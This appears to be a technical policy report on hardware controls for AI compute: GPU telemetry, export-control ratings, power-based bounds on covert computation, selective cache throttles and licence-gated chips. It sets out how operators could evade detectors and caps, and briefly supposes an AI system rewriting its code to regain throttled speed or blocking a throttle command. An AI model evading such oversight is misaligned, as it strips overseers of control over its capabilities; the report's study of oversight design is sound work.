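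Nvidia also has a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects telemetry from large numbers of chips. Converge Digest (2026) reported in May that it was available free to owners of recent data-centre GPUs. It combines the telemetry with attestation of the GPU's integrity. But Nvidia announced it as an optional tool for monitoring the health of a data centre's chips, and the program that sends the readings runs on the operator's own computers. The service shows that collecting telemetry on this scale is practical, but not that an inspector could trust the readings.

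Attestation can also fail. Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who broke Nvidia's confidential computing, the system behind these signed reports, at low cost. They also note that Nvidia does not intend the system to withstand advanced physical attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a workshop report by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists secure meters and tamper-proofing among the components that trustworthy reporting would need. It calls for more research on protecting chips against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

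Monfared and colleagues propose a test that doesn't rely on the counters. An outsider sends the chip a series of computing tasks and times the answers. A chip that is busy with something else, or whose memory is already full, answers late. The delay can reveal that a chip is doing undeclared work, but it gives little indication of what kind, and the tasks themselves use computing time and power.

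Alternatively, an inspector can attach their own sensor. The electric-current probes that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used are commercial products, and the operator's software can't change what they measure. An outside sensor can also check the chip's own readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a plug at the wall, and the readings generally agreed when the work was undisguised. Some disguises kept the computer's CPU busy, so the parts other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during undisguised AI and scientific programs, and the GPU's telemetry didn't show the difference.

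Gargiulo and Kulp say that an inspector using a probe would need physical access to the hardware, would probably have to monitor the site continuously, and would have to protect the probe from tampering. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need either a great many probes or more distant meters that each measure many chips in less detail. A probe outside the chip can alert an inspector to investigate, but it can't slow the chip down. A chip that throttles itself automatically has to rely on its own internal readings or on a secure signal from outside.

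## What does a cap on all work achieve, and whom else does it slow?

A throttle that slows all work will slow AI however well the operator disguises it, because the chip never has to identify the program. It also slows everyone else's programs. If 30 percent of a machine's work is restricted and a cap halves the speed of everything, the cap loses about 33 times as much permitted output as a detector with a 3 percent false positive rate would. The cap also has to limit the right part of the chip, since halving arithmetic speed barely affects decode.

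### What a chip can cap

A GPU consists largely of identical processing cores. The manufacturer can disable some of them, which reduces the arithmetic the chip can do per second. It can also lower the clock speed, which sets how many steps each core takes per second, or reduce memory bandwidth by giving the chip a narrower or slower connection to its memory.

An operator can't get around the cap by changing the number format, mixing workloads or rewriting the program, because no program can use a core that doesn't work. The manufacturer also doesn't have to update the cap when developers invent a new kind of model.

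Nvidia's mining limiter first failed because a signed driver leaked. If the manufacturer fixes the cap permanently, there is no such driver to leak. But the cap has to be physical, because users can sometimes reverse one that isn't. Owners of AMD's old Phenom II X3 processors could sometimes switch a disabled core back on, and software changes restored much of the speed that Nvidia had removed from its CMP 170HX mining card.

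A permanent cap can't be lifted for permitted work or tightened when a threat appears. Ma and Forzani object that static limits leave a chip unable to run frontier AI even when people want it to. They prefer a chip that runs at full speed until someone triggers the throttle. GPUs already adjust their clock speed and voltage to save power, and a clock throttle could use the same circuits. But a throttle that someone can switch on and off needs a secure way to receive the command, so it is less simple than a fixed cap.

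### How export controls rate a chip

US export controls are the main working example of a limit based on what a chip can do rather than what it is doing. They require a licence to sell chips above certain ratings to China and some other countries. This slows chips only indirectly, by giving manufacturers a reason to build slower versions for those markets.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, set out the rating formula. It starts from the multiply-accumulate, the basic step of matrix multiplication, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula is:

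total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bits per number

The score includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip supports several formats, the highest score counts. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 624 trillion at 8 bits, and scores 4,992 either way.

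The score uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, whether or not real programs reach it. Kimpson and colleagues measured 247 trillion 16-bit operations per second for matrix multiplication on an A100, about 79 percent of the published figure.

The rule also uses performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could get around a limit of 4,800 by combining several small, efficient chips that each scored less. The thresholds are:

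| Level of control | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The controls consider a chip's intended use at one point. If the manufacturer neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres, the controls apply only at scores of 4,800 or more, regardless of the chip's density, so most gaming cards are exempt.

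The cap applied to Nvidia's RTX 4090, the company's fastest gaming card in 2023. The card's published speed of 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives a score of about 5,285. To get below 4,800, Nvidia had to remove at least 9.2 percent of its arithmetic speed. According to Temsamani, in *Nvidia’s RTX 5090D will likely be identical to the standard GPU*, Nvidia cut the GPU by around 11 percent in the RTX 4090D, the version for China. That brings the score to about 4,700. People who bought the RTX 4090D to play games also got fewer cores, although the controls were aimed at military and AI uses.

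The bureau accepted this because, it said, China's policy of merging military and civilian technology had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes. The argument for a throttle that slows all work is similar.

### Arithmetic or memory?

The RTX 4090D kept the RTX 4090's full memory bandwidth of about 1 terabyte per second, which matters because memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of decode. An A100 running the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier examples can fetch data and do arithmetic at the same time, so each step takes at least as long as the slower of the two.

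| Work | No cap | Half the arithmetic speed | Half the memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decode step, 1 user | 7.8 ms | 7.8 ms | 15.7 ms |
| One decode step, 128 users with 2,048 tokens each | 25 ms | 25 ms | 49 ms |
| Prefill, 4,096 tokens | 210 ms | 420 ms | 210 ms |

In the second row, reading the weights and the KV caches takes 25 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 7. Doubling the arithmetic time to 14 milliseconds makes no difference, because the chip is still waiting for memory. The 128 users would notice the cap only if their conversations were very short, with almost no cache to read, in which case they would lose about 40 percent of their speed.

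A cap on arithmetic would be especially weak against agents. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, decode took more than 90 percent of the models' running time. If that decode was memory-bound, halving arithmetic speed would lengthen the running time by less than 10 percent, while halving memory bandwidth would nearly double it.

Whether a cap limits arithmetic or bandwidth also determines which other users it slows. Halving arithmetic speed would roughly double the running time of engineering programs that multiply large matrices, but barely affect a physics-based weather forecast. Halving bandwidth would do the reverse.

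Real chips do not follow this calculation exactly. Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 with its main memory bandwidth cut to an eighth. A purely memory-bound program would lose 87.5 percent of its speed, but decode lost 51 percent, which suggests that something else had been limiting it before the cut. Prefill lost 34 percent. When they instead slowed the clock of the on-chip network that carries data between cores and memory to an eighth of its normal speed, prefill lost 87 percent and decode 59 percent. Ma and Forzani did not develop clock throttles further because such throttles affect programs of all kinds, but that is an advantage for a cap on all work.

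The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since added a limit on memory bandwidth to the one on total processing performance. An application to export a chip to China can now get case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a score of 15,832 and 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X, with 20,800 and 6,000, both qualify according to the figures in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

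The definition of bandwidth includes every connection between the processor and its memory chips, wherever those chips sit, except connections already counted in a separate figure for links to other devices. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the bandwidth figure by moving some of the memory outside the chip's package.

### How much permitted work does a cap cost?

Ma and Forzani also simulated how disabling a chip's cores affects six programs that are not language models. The programs came from Nvidia's published code samples and covered scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. Disabling cores slowed nearly all of them, as well as prefill. These samples are small demonstrations, so the result is better evidence of how widely the harm spreads than of how much speed a full application would lose.

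Suppose a shared machine produces 100 units of output a day, 30 from restricted AI work and 70 from permitted work. A cap that halves the speed of every program reduces restricted output to 15 units and permitted output to 35. It therefore removes about 2.3 units of permitted output for each unit of restricted output it removes.

Suppose a detector halves the speed of only the work it flags. At the 3.06 percent false positive rate of Rahman and Tajdari's training classifier, the permitted users lose 70 × 0.0306 × 0.5, or 1.1 units. The table adds two cases in which the operator disguises the work. Their detection rates are the lowest that Rahman and Tajdari found against attackers who had studied the classifier, one before retraining and one after.

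| Throttle | Restricted output removed | Permitted output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on all work | 15 | 35 |
| Detector, no disguise (98.9% caught) | 14.8 | 1.1 |
| Detector, disguise after retraining (43% caught) | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Detector, disguise before retraining (6% caught) | 0.9 | 1.1 |

These rates are for training, not inference, and the calculation leaves out any speed the operator loses by disguising the work. It still shows that the choice depends on whether the operator tries to evade detection, and how well. If the operator is honest, the detector removes almost as much restricted output as the cap, but only about a thirty-third as much permitted output. It may remove very little of a skilled evader's restricted output, while its mistakes continue to slow honest users.

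Which throttle is better depends on how harmful the restricted work is. We can measure that harm as *k*, the number of units of permitted output that society would give up to remove one unit of restricted output. If restricted work is not disguised, the cap is better than the detector only when *k* is above about 206. If the work is disguised and the detector catches 43 percent of it, the cap is better when *k* is above 4. If the detector catches only 6 percent, that threshold falls to 2.4. When *k* is below 2.3, the cap does more harm than having no throttle.

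Someone who thinks fast AI agents could cause a catastrophe would put *k* far above 4, while someone mainly worried about the pace of job losses might not. The calculation treats harm as proportional to output, but if people can supervise an AI system only below a certain speed, a cap that leaves it slightly above that speed may achieve almost nothing.

The mix of work on a machine matters as much as the detector. On a chatbot company's machine where 90 percent of the output is restricted, the same cap removes 45 units of restricted output and only 5 units of permitted output. On a university machine where 1 percent is restricted, it removes 99 units of permitted output for each restricted unit. Regulators can therefore reduce the loss of permitted output by capping only the chips that mostly run AI, much as the export rules treat data-centre chips more strictly than gaming cards. This sorts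 workloads crudely, but it happens once, at the point of sale, and doesn't need a detector.

### Making up the lost speed

A restricted operator can get around a cap by buying more chips. Two accelerators at half speed can serve as many users as one at full speed. They can also answer a single user faster than one capped chip could if the operator splits the model's weights between them, because each chip then reads only half the weights for every token. Communication between the chips offsets some of this gain. A cap on each chip therefore raises the price of a fast AI system but does not limit its speed unless someone also limits how many chips an operator can connect.

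The operator can also offset a cap by reducing the work. If a cap halves memory bandwidth, storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes to read and brings decode for one user back to about 7.8 milliseconds per token. A scientist whose program needs 64-bit numbers cannot do this. Over time, a general cap could therefore slow permitted users more than the AI developers it is meant to slow, though developers who already use short formats have less room to shorten them further.

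A clock cap can also reduce the energy used per operation, because chips need less voltage at lower clock speeds. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that energy per operation varies by a factor of about 1.5 across the normal range of voltages. An operator with spare chips but limited electricity could therefore recover part of the lost output by running more chips at the capped speed.

Export regulators have added limits to address the problem of numbers. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter applying for case-by-case review must show that the total processing performance of the chips of a given model sent to China and Macau is no more than 50 percent of that shipped to US customers. The exporter must also list intended remote users in China and several other countries, because a buyer can rent out a chip remotely. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips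 abroad* (2026) reports a further US rule, from November 2026, that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as restricting remote access. All these conditions depend on paperwork and inspection, because the chip runs at the same speed for every user.

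### Is quantity easier to check than kind?

A rule could limit how much computation an operator does, regardless of its purpose. An inspector would then need to measure only the amount, which sounds easier than recognising a language model. A power meter seems suited to this because every operation uses energy.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* shows that this works less well than it sounds, because the same power reading is consistent with very different amounts of computation. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values of the numbers, the distance the data travels and the chip's voltage. When Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplication on an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so one joule could power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. The number format accounted for most of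 this range, a factor of 13.5, while the values of the numbers accounted for a factor of 1.9.

They express the uncertainty as a bound, *β*. Suppose an operator declares some work and the inspector knows that it ran. Then *β* is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the power reading can't rule out, divided by the most computation the chip could do in the same period in the declared number format. A *β* of 0.1 would mean that undeclared work of up to a tenth of the chip's capacity could escape notice.

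Two things limit the undeclared work. It has to fit within the energy that the inspector can't account for, and it has to fit in the time the declared work leaves free. The bound is the smaller of the two:

*β* = the smaller of *h*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*r*₃ + *b* and (1 − *h*)*g*

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and *r*₃ is the lowest energy per undeclared operation. The term *b* covers uncertainty about the power the chip draws for anything other than computing, and *g* is how much faster the undeclared work can run because of its number format.

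For declared 16-bit work on an A100, the energies are 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, *b* is about 0.26 and *g* is 2. The worst case comes when the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity, where both limits equal 1.16. The bound can exceed 1 because the A100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If the declared work really fills the chip, *h* is 1 and the bound is zero, because no time is left for other work.

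An inspector can tighten the bound with more information, and each row below adds to the ones above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Bound |
|---|---|
| The power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
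| The chip's background power is that of a chip in use, not an idle one | 0.059 |

The last two rows depend on assumptions about the operator. The energy figure for undeclared work comes from two configurations of one layer of one model, and other useful work might need less energy. The second row requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues write that no method of establishing it is ready for use. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work barely helps and the bound stays at about 1.

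The value of 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes the best case for the operator in every respect at once. In a test, the researchers hid computation equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. All the measurements come from the internal energy counter of one model of chip, whereas a real inspector would use an outside meter that also picks up other equipment. The researchers did not extend the bound to many chips. If the figure of 0.059 held across a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, the undetected work could equal the output of 5,900 of them.

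The amount of work a chip does is therefore not always easier to check than the kind of work. The rhythm of a power signal can reveal training quite reliably when nobody disguises it, while the total energy gives only a loose estimate of how much computation the chip did. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the detailed signal might narrow this estimate, because real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily, but they did not test this.

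Limiting the amount of computation from inside the chip is much easier than measuring it from outside. Disabling some of a chip's cores lowers its maximum speed, and nobody has to infer that maximum from a power reading. For example, 1,000 chips that each do at most 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second can together do no more than about 2.6 × 10²² operations in a day. Reaching 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training, would take them at least 39 days, or 19 if they ran twice as fast at 8 bits. This limit holds whatever the operator runs, provided the inspector has counted all the chips.

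An outsider can also check the cap without monitoring the chip's use. The January 2026 rule requires an independent US laboratory to confirm the processing performance and memory bandwidth of the chips in each shipment before export, though it may test only a representative sample. A physical cap needs testing only once, because later software can't restore the missing cores. But if the manufacturer sets the limit in firmware, the chip could pass the same test and run faster after it reaches the buyer. Temsamani expected that someone would probably unlock any card whose chip Nvidia had not physically cut.

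## Can hardware slow language models more than other programs without recognising them?

Hardware can do this, at least in simulation. Engineers at Princeton University simulated four selective throttles, each of which restricts part of a GPU's memory system. At full strength, each throttle cut the speed of either a language model's prefill or its decode by 63 to 80 percent, while most of the six other programs they tried slowed far less. But the effect depends on how a program uses memory, so scientific programs that multiply large matrices would probably slow down too, though nobody seems to have tested them.

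Nvidia has also sold the RTX 5090D, a graphics card that keeps its full specification for games but has a 29 percent lower AI rating.

### Four limits on a GPU's memory

Data passes through several memories on its way to a GPU's arithmetic units. The main memory is the largest and slowest. The L2 cache, which serves all the chip's cores, keeps copies of recently used data. Each core also has a small, fast memory, called shared memory because the threads running on that core share it. Ma and Forzani tested ten limits on these memories and the links between them, and chose four.

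The first limit shrinks the L2 cache, which is divided into many sets, each with 16 slots called ways. Each piece of data can go into only one set. The throttle stops the chip from putting new data into some of the ways. With two of the 16 left, prefill lost 80 percent of its speed, because many cores need the same data during prefill and have to fetch it from main memory again when the smaller cache has dropped it. Decode lost only 3 percent because it reuses little data from the cache. Removing whole sets also slowed prefill, but erratically, because it changed where the chip stored each piece of data.

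The second limit adds a delay before the cache handles each request. This mostly slows decode, which has little arithmetic to do during the delay.

The third limits how often the cache can respond. A counter issues one credit every few clock cycles, and the cache needs a credit to send each response. Prefill slows the most because the cores running it read from the cache at a high rate.

The fourth limit applies to shared memory, which has 32 banks that can each handle one access per cycle. The throttle groups the banks so that fewer accesses can go ahead at once, down to a minimum of four. One of the Princeton engineers designed this limit in an undergraduate thesis, *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), using the code engineers write to describe circuits before manufacture.

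The table shows the loss of speed when each resource falls to an eighth of normal, or when the delay rises to eight times normal. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

| Limit | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost | Flip-flops added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cache ways | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer cache responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | None |

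These additions are tiny on a chip with tens of billions of transistors, and they resemble circuits that chip designers already use. Intel's processors, for example, can reserve cache ways for high-priority programs.

But the estimate for the cache delay looks too low. It gives each of the cache's 40 banks room for one delayed request, but a request can wait up to 1,600 cycles, and many others will arrive in that time. If they all had to queue behind it, almost no data would get through and prefill would slow drastically too, which did not happen in the simulation. Storing one new request per cycle would take 1,600 slots per bank, or about 2 megabytes in total. This is small compared with the A100's 40-megabyte cache, but about 1,500 times the estimate.

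The chip can change each limit in one cycle, but programs take longer to settle at their new speed. In the simulation, prefill settled within about 5,000 cycles after the limit on shared memory changed, and within about 7,000 after the limit on responses changed. It took about 80,000 cycles to settle after a cut in cache ways, because data already in the closed ways stayed usable until the chip replaced it. Ma and Forzani give this time as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz it is about 57 microseconds. Either is much shorter than the seconds or minutes a model takes to write a long answer.

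### Slowing both phases

An operator can run prefill and decode on separate chips, so a throttle that slowed only one phase would leave some chips at nearly full speed. A throttle on language models would therefore need at least two limits. If the effects of the first two limits were independent, applying both at full strength would slow prefill and decode each to about 19 percent of normal speed.

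The effects of different limits often overlap. Ma and Forzani set pairs of limits so that each alone would roughly halve speed, which would leave about a quarter of normal speed if their effects were independent. Most pairs slowed the program less than that, because once one part of the chip is holding up the work, restricting another makes less difference. A few pairs slowed it more. In prefill, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well has a larger effect.

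Operators could also shift their work between the two patterns. Ma and Forzani varied the number of tokens the chip processed together from 128 to 4,096. The cache delay worked best on small batches and the other three limits worked best on large ones, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024 tokens. An operator serving 128 users could reach 512 by guessing four tokens ahead for each, or could mix some prefill into the same batch. Either change would weaken the effect of the delay but strengthen the effect of the other limits. The simulations did not cover batches below 128, so they don't show how much a single user's chatbot would slow down.

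The decode results may also overstate how much the added delay would slow agents. The 80 percent loss comes from multiplying by the model's weights. Attention, which reads the KV cache, was far less sensitive to the delay because main-memory bandwidth limits its speed. Ma and Forzani found that this made little difference overall, but their simulated conversations averaged 2,048 tokens and never exceeded 4,096, while the median prompt for GitHub Copilot's agent was 68,000 tokens. In the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, a prompt that long has a KV cache of about 8.9 gigabytes, so with only two such users the chip would read more cache than weights at each step.

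The cache delay would therefore probably slow agents with long histories by less than 80 percent. A limit on main-memory bandwidth would affect attention more directly, but it would be less selective.

### Which other programs slow down?

Ma and Forzani tested selectivity on six programs from Nvidia's code samples. The three limits on the L2 cache slowed all six much less than they slowed the language model. The limit on shared memory also slowed every program except FDTD3d much less than it slowed the language model.

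Ma and Forzani name only one of the six, FDTD3d, which repeatedly updates each point on a three-dimensional grid from the values of its neighbours. Weather forecasts, earthquake models and simulations of radio waves often work in a similar way, so a limit on shared memory might slow some of the permitted work that people most want to protect.

The evidence that the other three limits spare permitted work is weak. The samples are small demonstrations, which Ma and Forzani ran with their default settings. An eighth of the A100's cache is 5 megabytes, and a program whose data fits in that space would hardly slow down without the rest, but a full-sized version might. All the tests used a simulated A100, and Ma and Forzani expect the exact effects to differ on other chips.

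The most important missing test is one on scientific programs that multiply large matrices. Ma and Forzani sort their samples into scientific computing, format conversion and graphics, and don't mention any that multiply matrices. The prefill workload they slowed was itself a matrix multiplication from CUTLASS, a general-purpose Nvidia library. If a chemistry program multiplied matrices of the same size in the same number format, the chip would do the same work and slow down by the same amount.

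A limit on cache responses might slow programs that use 64-bit numbers less than those that use 16-bit numbers. On an A100, 64-bit matrix multiplication does about a sixteenth as many operations per second as 16-bit, on numbers four times as long, so with the same method it would need only about a quarter as much data per second from the cache. But this wouldn't help equation solvers that do most of their work in 16 bits.

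A selective throttle would still slow other AI programs, such as AlphaFold and ProtGPT2, unless someone switched it off.

How much output permitted users lose therefore depends on what they run. In the earlier example of a shared machine with 30 units of restricted output and 70 of permitted output, halving the speed of everything removed 15 units of restricted output and 35 of permitted output. Suppose a selective throttle halves the speed of the restricted work but slows permitted work only where it consists of dense matrix calculations, also by half. Permitted users then lose 7 units if those calculations make up a fifth of their work, and 21 if they make up three-fifths.

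### Could better software recover the lost speed?

Ma and Forzani argue that an operator, or an AI system that can rewrite its own code, could recover very little of the lost speed. The programs they used already divide the work into blocks, balance it between cores and load data while they calculate. Once the chip is throttled, the restricted resource limits the whole program's speed, and they expect only "marginal" room for further improvement. But they didn't retune any program for the throttled chip to test this.

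A rough calculation partly supports them. Their matrix program computes blocks of 128 × 128 results. For each one, a core loads 128 rows of one matrix and 128 columns of the other. A 256 × 128 block gives twice as many results from 384 rows and columns instead of 256, so it needs 25 percent less data per result. If cache responses were the only limit, these larger blocks would raise prefill speed from 34 percent of normal to about 45 percent. Much larger blocks would not fit in the core.

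Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve the data again, and the two changes together could bring prefill back to about 90 percent of its original speed. This is the best case for the operator, since something else would probably limit the program before it reached that speed. An operator who already used 8-bit numbers would gain less, but one who didn't could recover most of the lost speed without switching to a smaller model.

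Software can also hide a delay by requesting data earlier. The longest delay in the design, 1,600 cycles, lasts about 1.1 microseconds. The A100's main memory can deliver about 2.3 megabytes in that time, so a program that always had that much data on its way could in principle keep the memory busy. The data would easily fit in the cores' shared memories, which hold about 18 megabytes in total. However, the chip can track only a limited number of requests at once, and this may be what slowed decode in the simulation. Finding out would require rewriting the program and running it.

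Rewriting programs for unusual hardware is also getting easier. The programme of ISCA (2026), a computer architecture conference, lists a Meta paper on KernelEvolve, a system in which AI agents write low-level code for several kinds of accelerator. A throttled chip is in effect another kind of accelerator, so the claim that little speed can be recovered should be tested with software written for the throttled chip.

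### When would the throttle switch on?

The four limits work without identifying a program, but someone still has to decide when to use them. Ma and Forzani leave this open, but suggest that a chip might one day classify a model's behaviour internally, if researchers learn enough about how models work. Otherwise, the outside authority would send its signed command. An AI system or a hostile operator might try to block that command, and if they succeeded, a throttle that is off until the command arrives would stay off.

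A graded and selective limit would at least make mistakes less harmful. Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown suits only a threat that is both certain and severe, since it stops every program on the chip. With eight levels for each limit, the authority could respond to a weak suspicion with a mild slowdown and increase it later. If the suspicion proved wrong, most other programs on the chip would have lost little speed.

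The limit on shared memory could also apply to only some cores. In the simulation, the limit put almost no extra load on the rest of the memory system, so programs on the other cores could continue normally. But the operator or the chip would have to know which cores were running the suspect program, and that would require a detector or a trustworthy declaration.

### Chips made for games but not for AI

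A manufacturer could also build a selective limit permanently into a chip. One reason to do so is that some gaming GPUs exempt from export controls could substitute for data-centre chips in certain AI work, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) proposes writing the rules in terms of a chip's internal design, so that manufacturers could build gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI. Ning and Wentzlaff found that a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed only loosely predicts how fast it runs a given workload. Adding other design limits to the rule narrowed the range of possible performance by a factor of up to 42.4.

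They also found that a manufacturer can regain some speed within the existing rules. Their best permitted designs were 4 percent faster in prefill and 27 percent faster in decode than a restricted baseline chip. A permanent selective limit therefore has to withstand chip designers as well as programmers who optimise around it.

### What Nvidia changed in the RTX 5090D

In January 2025, Nvidia announced the RTX 5090D, a version of its RTX 5090 gaming card for China. Nvidia had made the previous model, the RTX 4090D, by removing cores, which slowed all kinds of work. The RTX 5090D kept all 21,760 of the RTX 5090's cores, its clock speeds and its 32 gigabytes of memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, only the AI rating changed, from 3,352 trillion operations per second to 2,375.

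The new rating is just under the export limit of 4,800. Nvidia's figure of 2,375 is for 4-bit numbers and includes a technique that doubles the quoted speed by skipping zeros. The export formula doesn't count that doubling, so the score is half of 2,375 multiplied by 4 bits, or 4,750. The ordinary RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 by the same method.

This limit targets matrix arithmetic. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page links the card's matrix units to both AI work and DLSS, the neural upscaler for games, so the limit could in principle affect gamers. Tom's Hardware doubted they would notice, because the RTX 5090D still has 31 percent more AI throughput than the next card down, the RTX 5080.

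A user running a small language model might not notice much of a slowdown either, because decode for one user depends on memory bandwidth, which is 1.79 terabytes per second on both cards. Prefill and large batches could take up to 41 percent longer.

### Did the card contain an AI detector?

Before the card went on sale, a user of the Chinese hardware forum Chiphell claimed that it would also detect AI inference or cryptocurrency mining and lock its performance three seconds later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. The card was also said to prevent overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed) and not to work alongside other GPUs. If this were true, Nvidia would have extended the idea of its mining limiter to AI.

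The original report was weak evidence. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* relied on a machine translation of the forum post and inferred from it that the lock would reduce the card's power. Tom's Hardware reported that the lock applied to AI inference but apparently not to generative AI, which is hard to reconcile because a generative model produces its output by inference.

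Later tests contradict part of the claim. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W* describes how Asus China general manager Tony Yu overclocked one of the cards using liquid nitrogen. Yu had modified the card's circuit board, so an ordinary owner might not be able to do the same, but his result shows that Nvidia had not made overclocking impossible. PassMark's *GeForce RTX 5090 D vs GeForce RTX 5090* comparison lists the same clock speed and 575-watt power limit for both cards.

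AI benchmarks are more relevant. Wccftech's *China Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks* reports that the Chinese site Expreview tested the RTX 5090D and a successor with less memory, and found the successor about 10 percent slower in AI tests. Expreview could evidently run AI programs on both cards, which would be surprising if both locked up after three seconds.

These tests weren't designed to look for a detector, so they can't rule out one that responds only to certain programs. But they provide no evidence that Nvidia shipped one, and a fixed limit on the matrix units would lower the AI rating without one.

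It is less clear how Nvidia applied the limit. Tom's Hardware attributes it to the driver, whereas *Second best not good enough, says China* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the successor's limit is in firmware. Nvidia did not do it by disabling cores, since the RTX 5090D has as many working cores as the RTX 5090. If the limit depends on software, someone may be able to remove it, as owners did with the limits on the CMP 170HX mining card.

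### Limiting memory instead

The successor, the RTX 5090 D v2, has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a narrower memory connection. Peddie argues that this makes the card unsuitable for serious AI work, which is probably true for very large models. But a limit on memory size affects only models that no longer fit. A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes in 16-bit format, too much for the new card, but only 14 gigabytes in 8-bit format. An operator could often get round the limit by compressing the model.

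Expreview's results also show how hard it is to confine such a limit to AI. The v2 was only about 2 percent slower than the RTX 5090D in games, so Nvidia largely protected gamers, the card's main users. But it was up to 25 percent slower in productivity programs, compared with 10 percent in AI tests, so some people doing other professional work lost more speed than those using the card for AI.

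## Could a chip stay slow until its user shows that the work is permitted?

Engineers could probably build such a chip, though no AI chip of 2026 seems to work this way. The manufacturer would cap the chip's speed by default, and the cap would lift only for a program that the user had declared and an authority had approved. This would suit a weather centre that runs the same code every day but burden a university whose programs change constantly. It also would not stop a company's customers from running agents on an approved language model.

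A detector like Nvidia's mining limiter lets programs it doesn't recognise run at full speed, whereas a default cap slows them. Under a default cap, an operator gains nothing by making a language model look unfamiliar, and has to pass it off as a particular approved program instead.

Blocking messages to the chip doesn't help the operator either, because a chip that needs regular permission slows down when the messages stop, unlike Ma and Forzani's throttle, which slows the chip only on command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that requiring regular permission is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip.

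### From declaration to full speed and back

Two published ideas supply most of the parts. In offline licensing, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a digital licence allows a chip to do a set amount of work. Once the chip has done it, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until it receives another licence. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, add a second processor that checks what the AI chip is doing. Petrie and colleagues would seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure, where the second processor could inspect all the instructions and data going in and out. Together, these ideas suggest the following procedure:

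1. The user sends the program to the approving authority and says which chips will run it. If the rules permit the program, the authority records its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the program's files. Changing a single character of the program changes the hash.
2. The user loads the program, and the hardware signs a report that includes the hash of what it loaded.
3. The authority compares this hash with the approved one. If they match, it signs a licence that states the chip's identity number, the licence's own number and an allowance of time or computation.
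4. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, so that nobody can forge a licence, use it twice or copy it to another chip. It then lifts the cap.
5. A meter on the chip counts down the allowance. At zero, the cap returns and the user needs a new licence.

The authority has to decide whether the declared work is allowed and confirm that the declaration is true. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats these as separate problems and addresses only the second. Hardware can help confirm a declaration, but it can't decide what the rules should permit.

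The licence also has to stay tied to the program. If it unlocked the chip for any program, a user could load a weather model, get the licence and then switch to a language model. The cap would have to return whenever the loaded software changed. A flexHEG's second processor could check for such changes.

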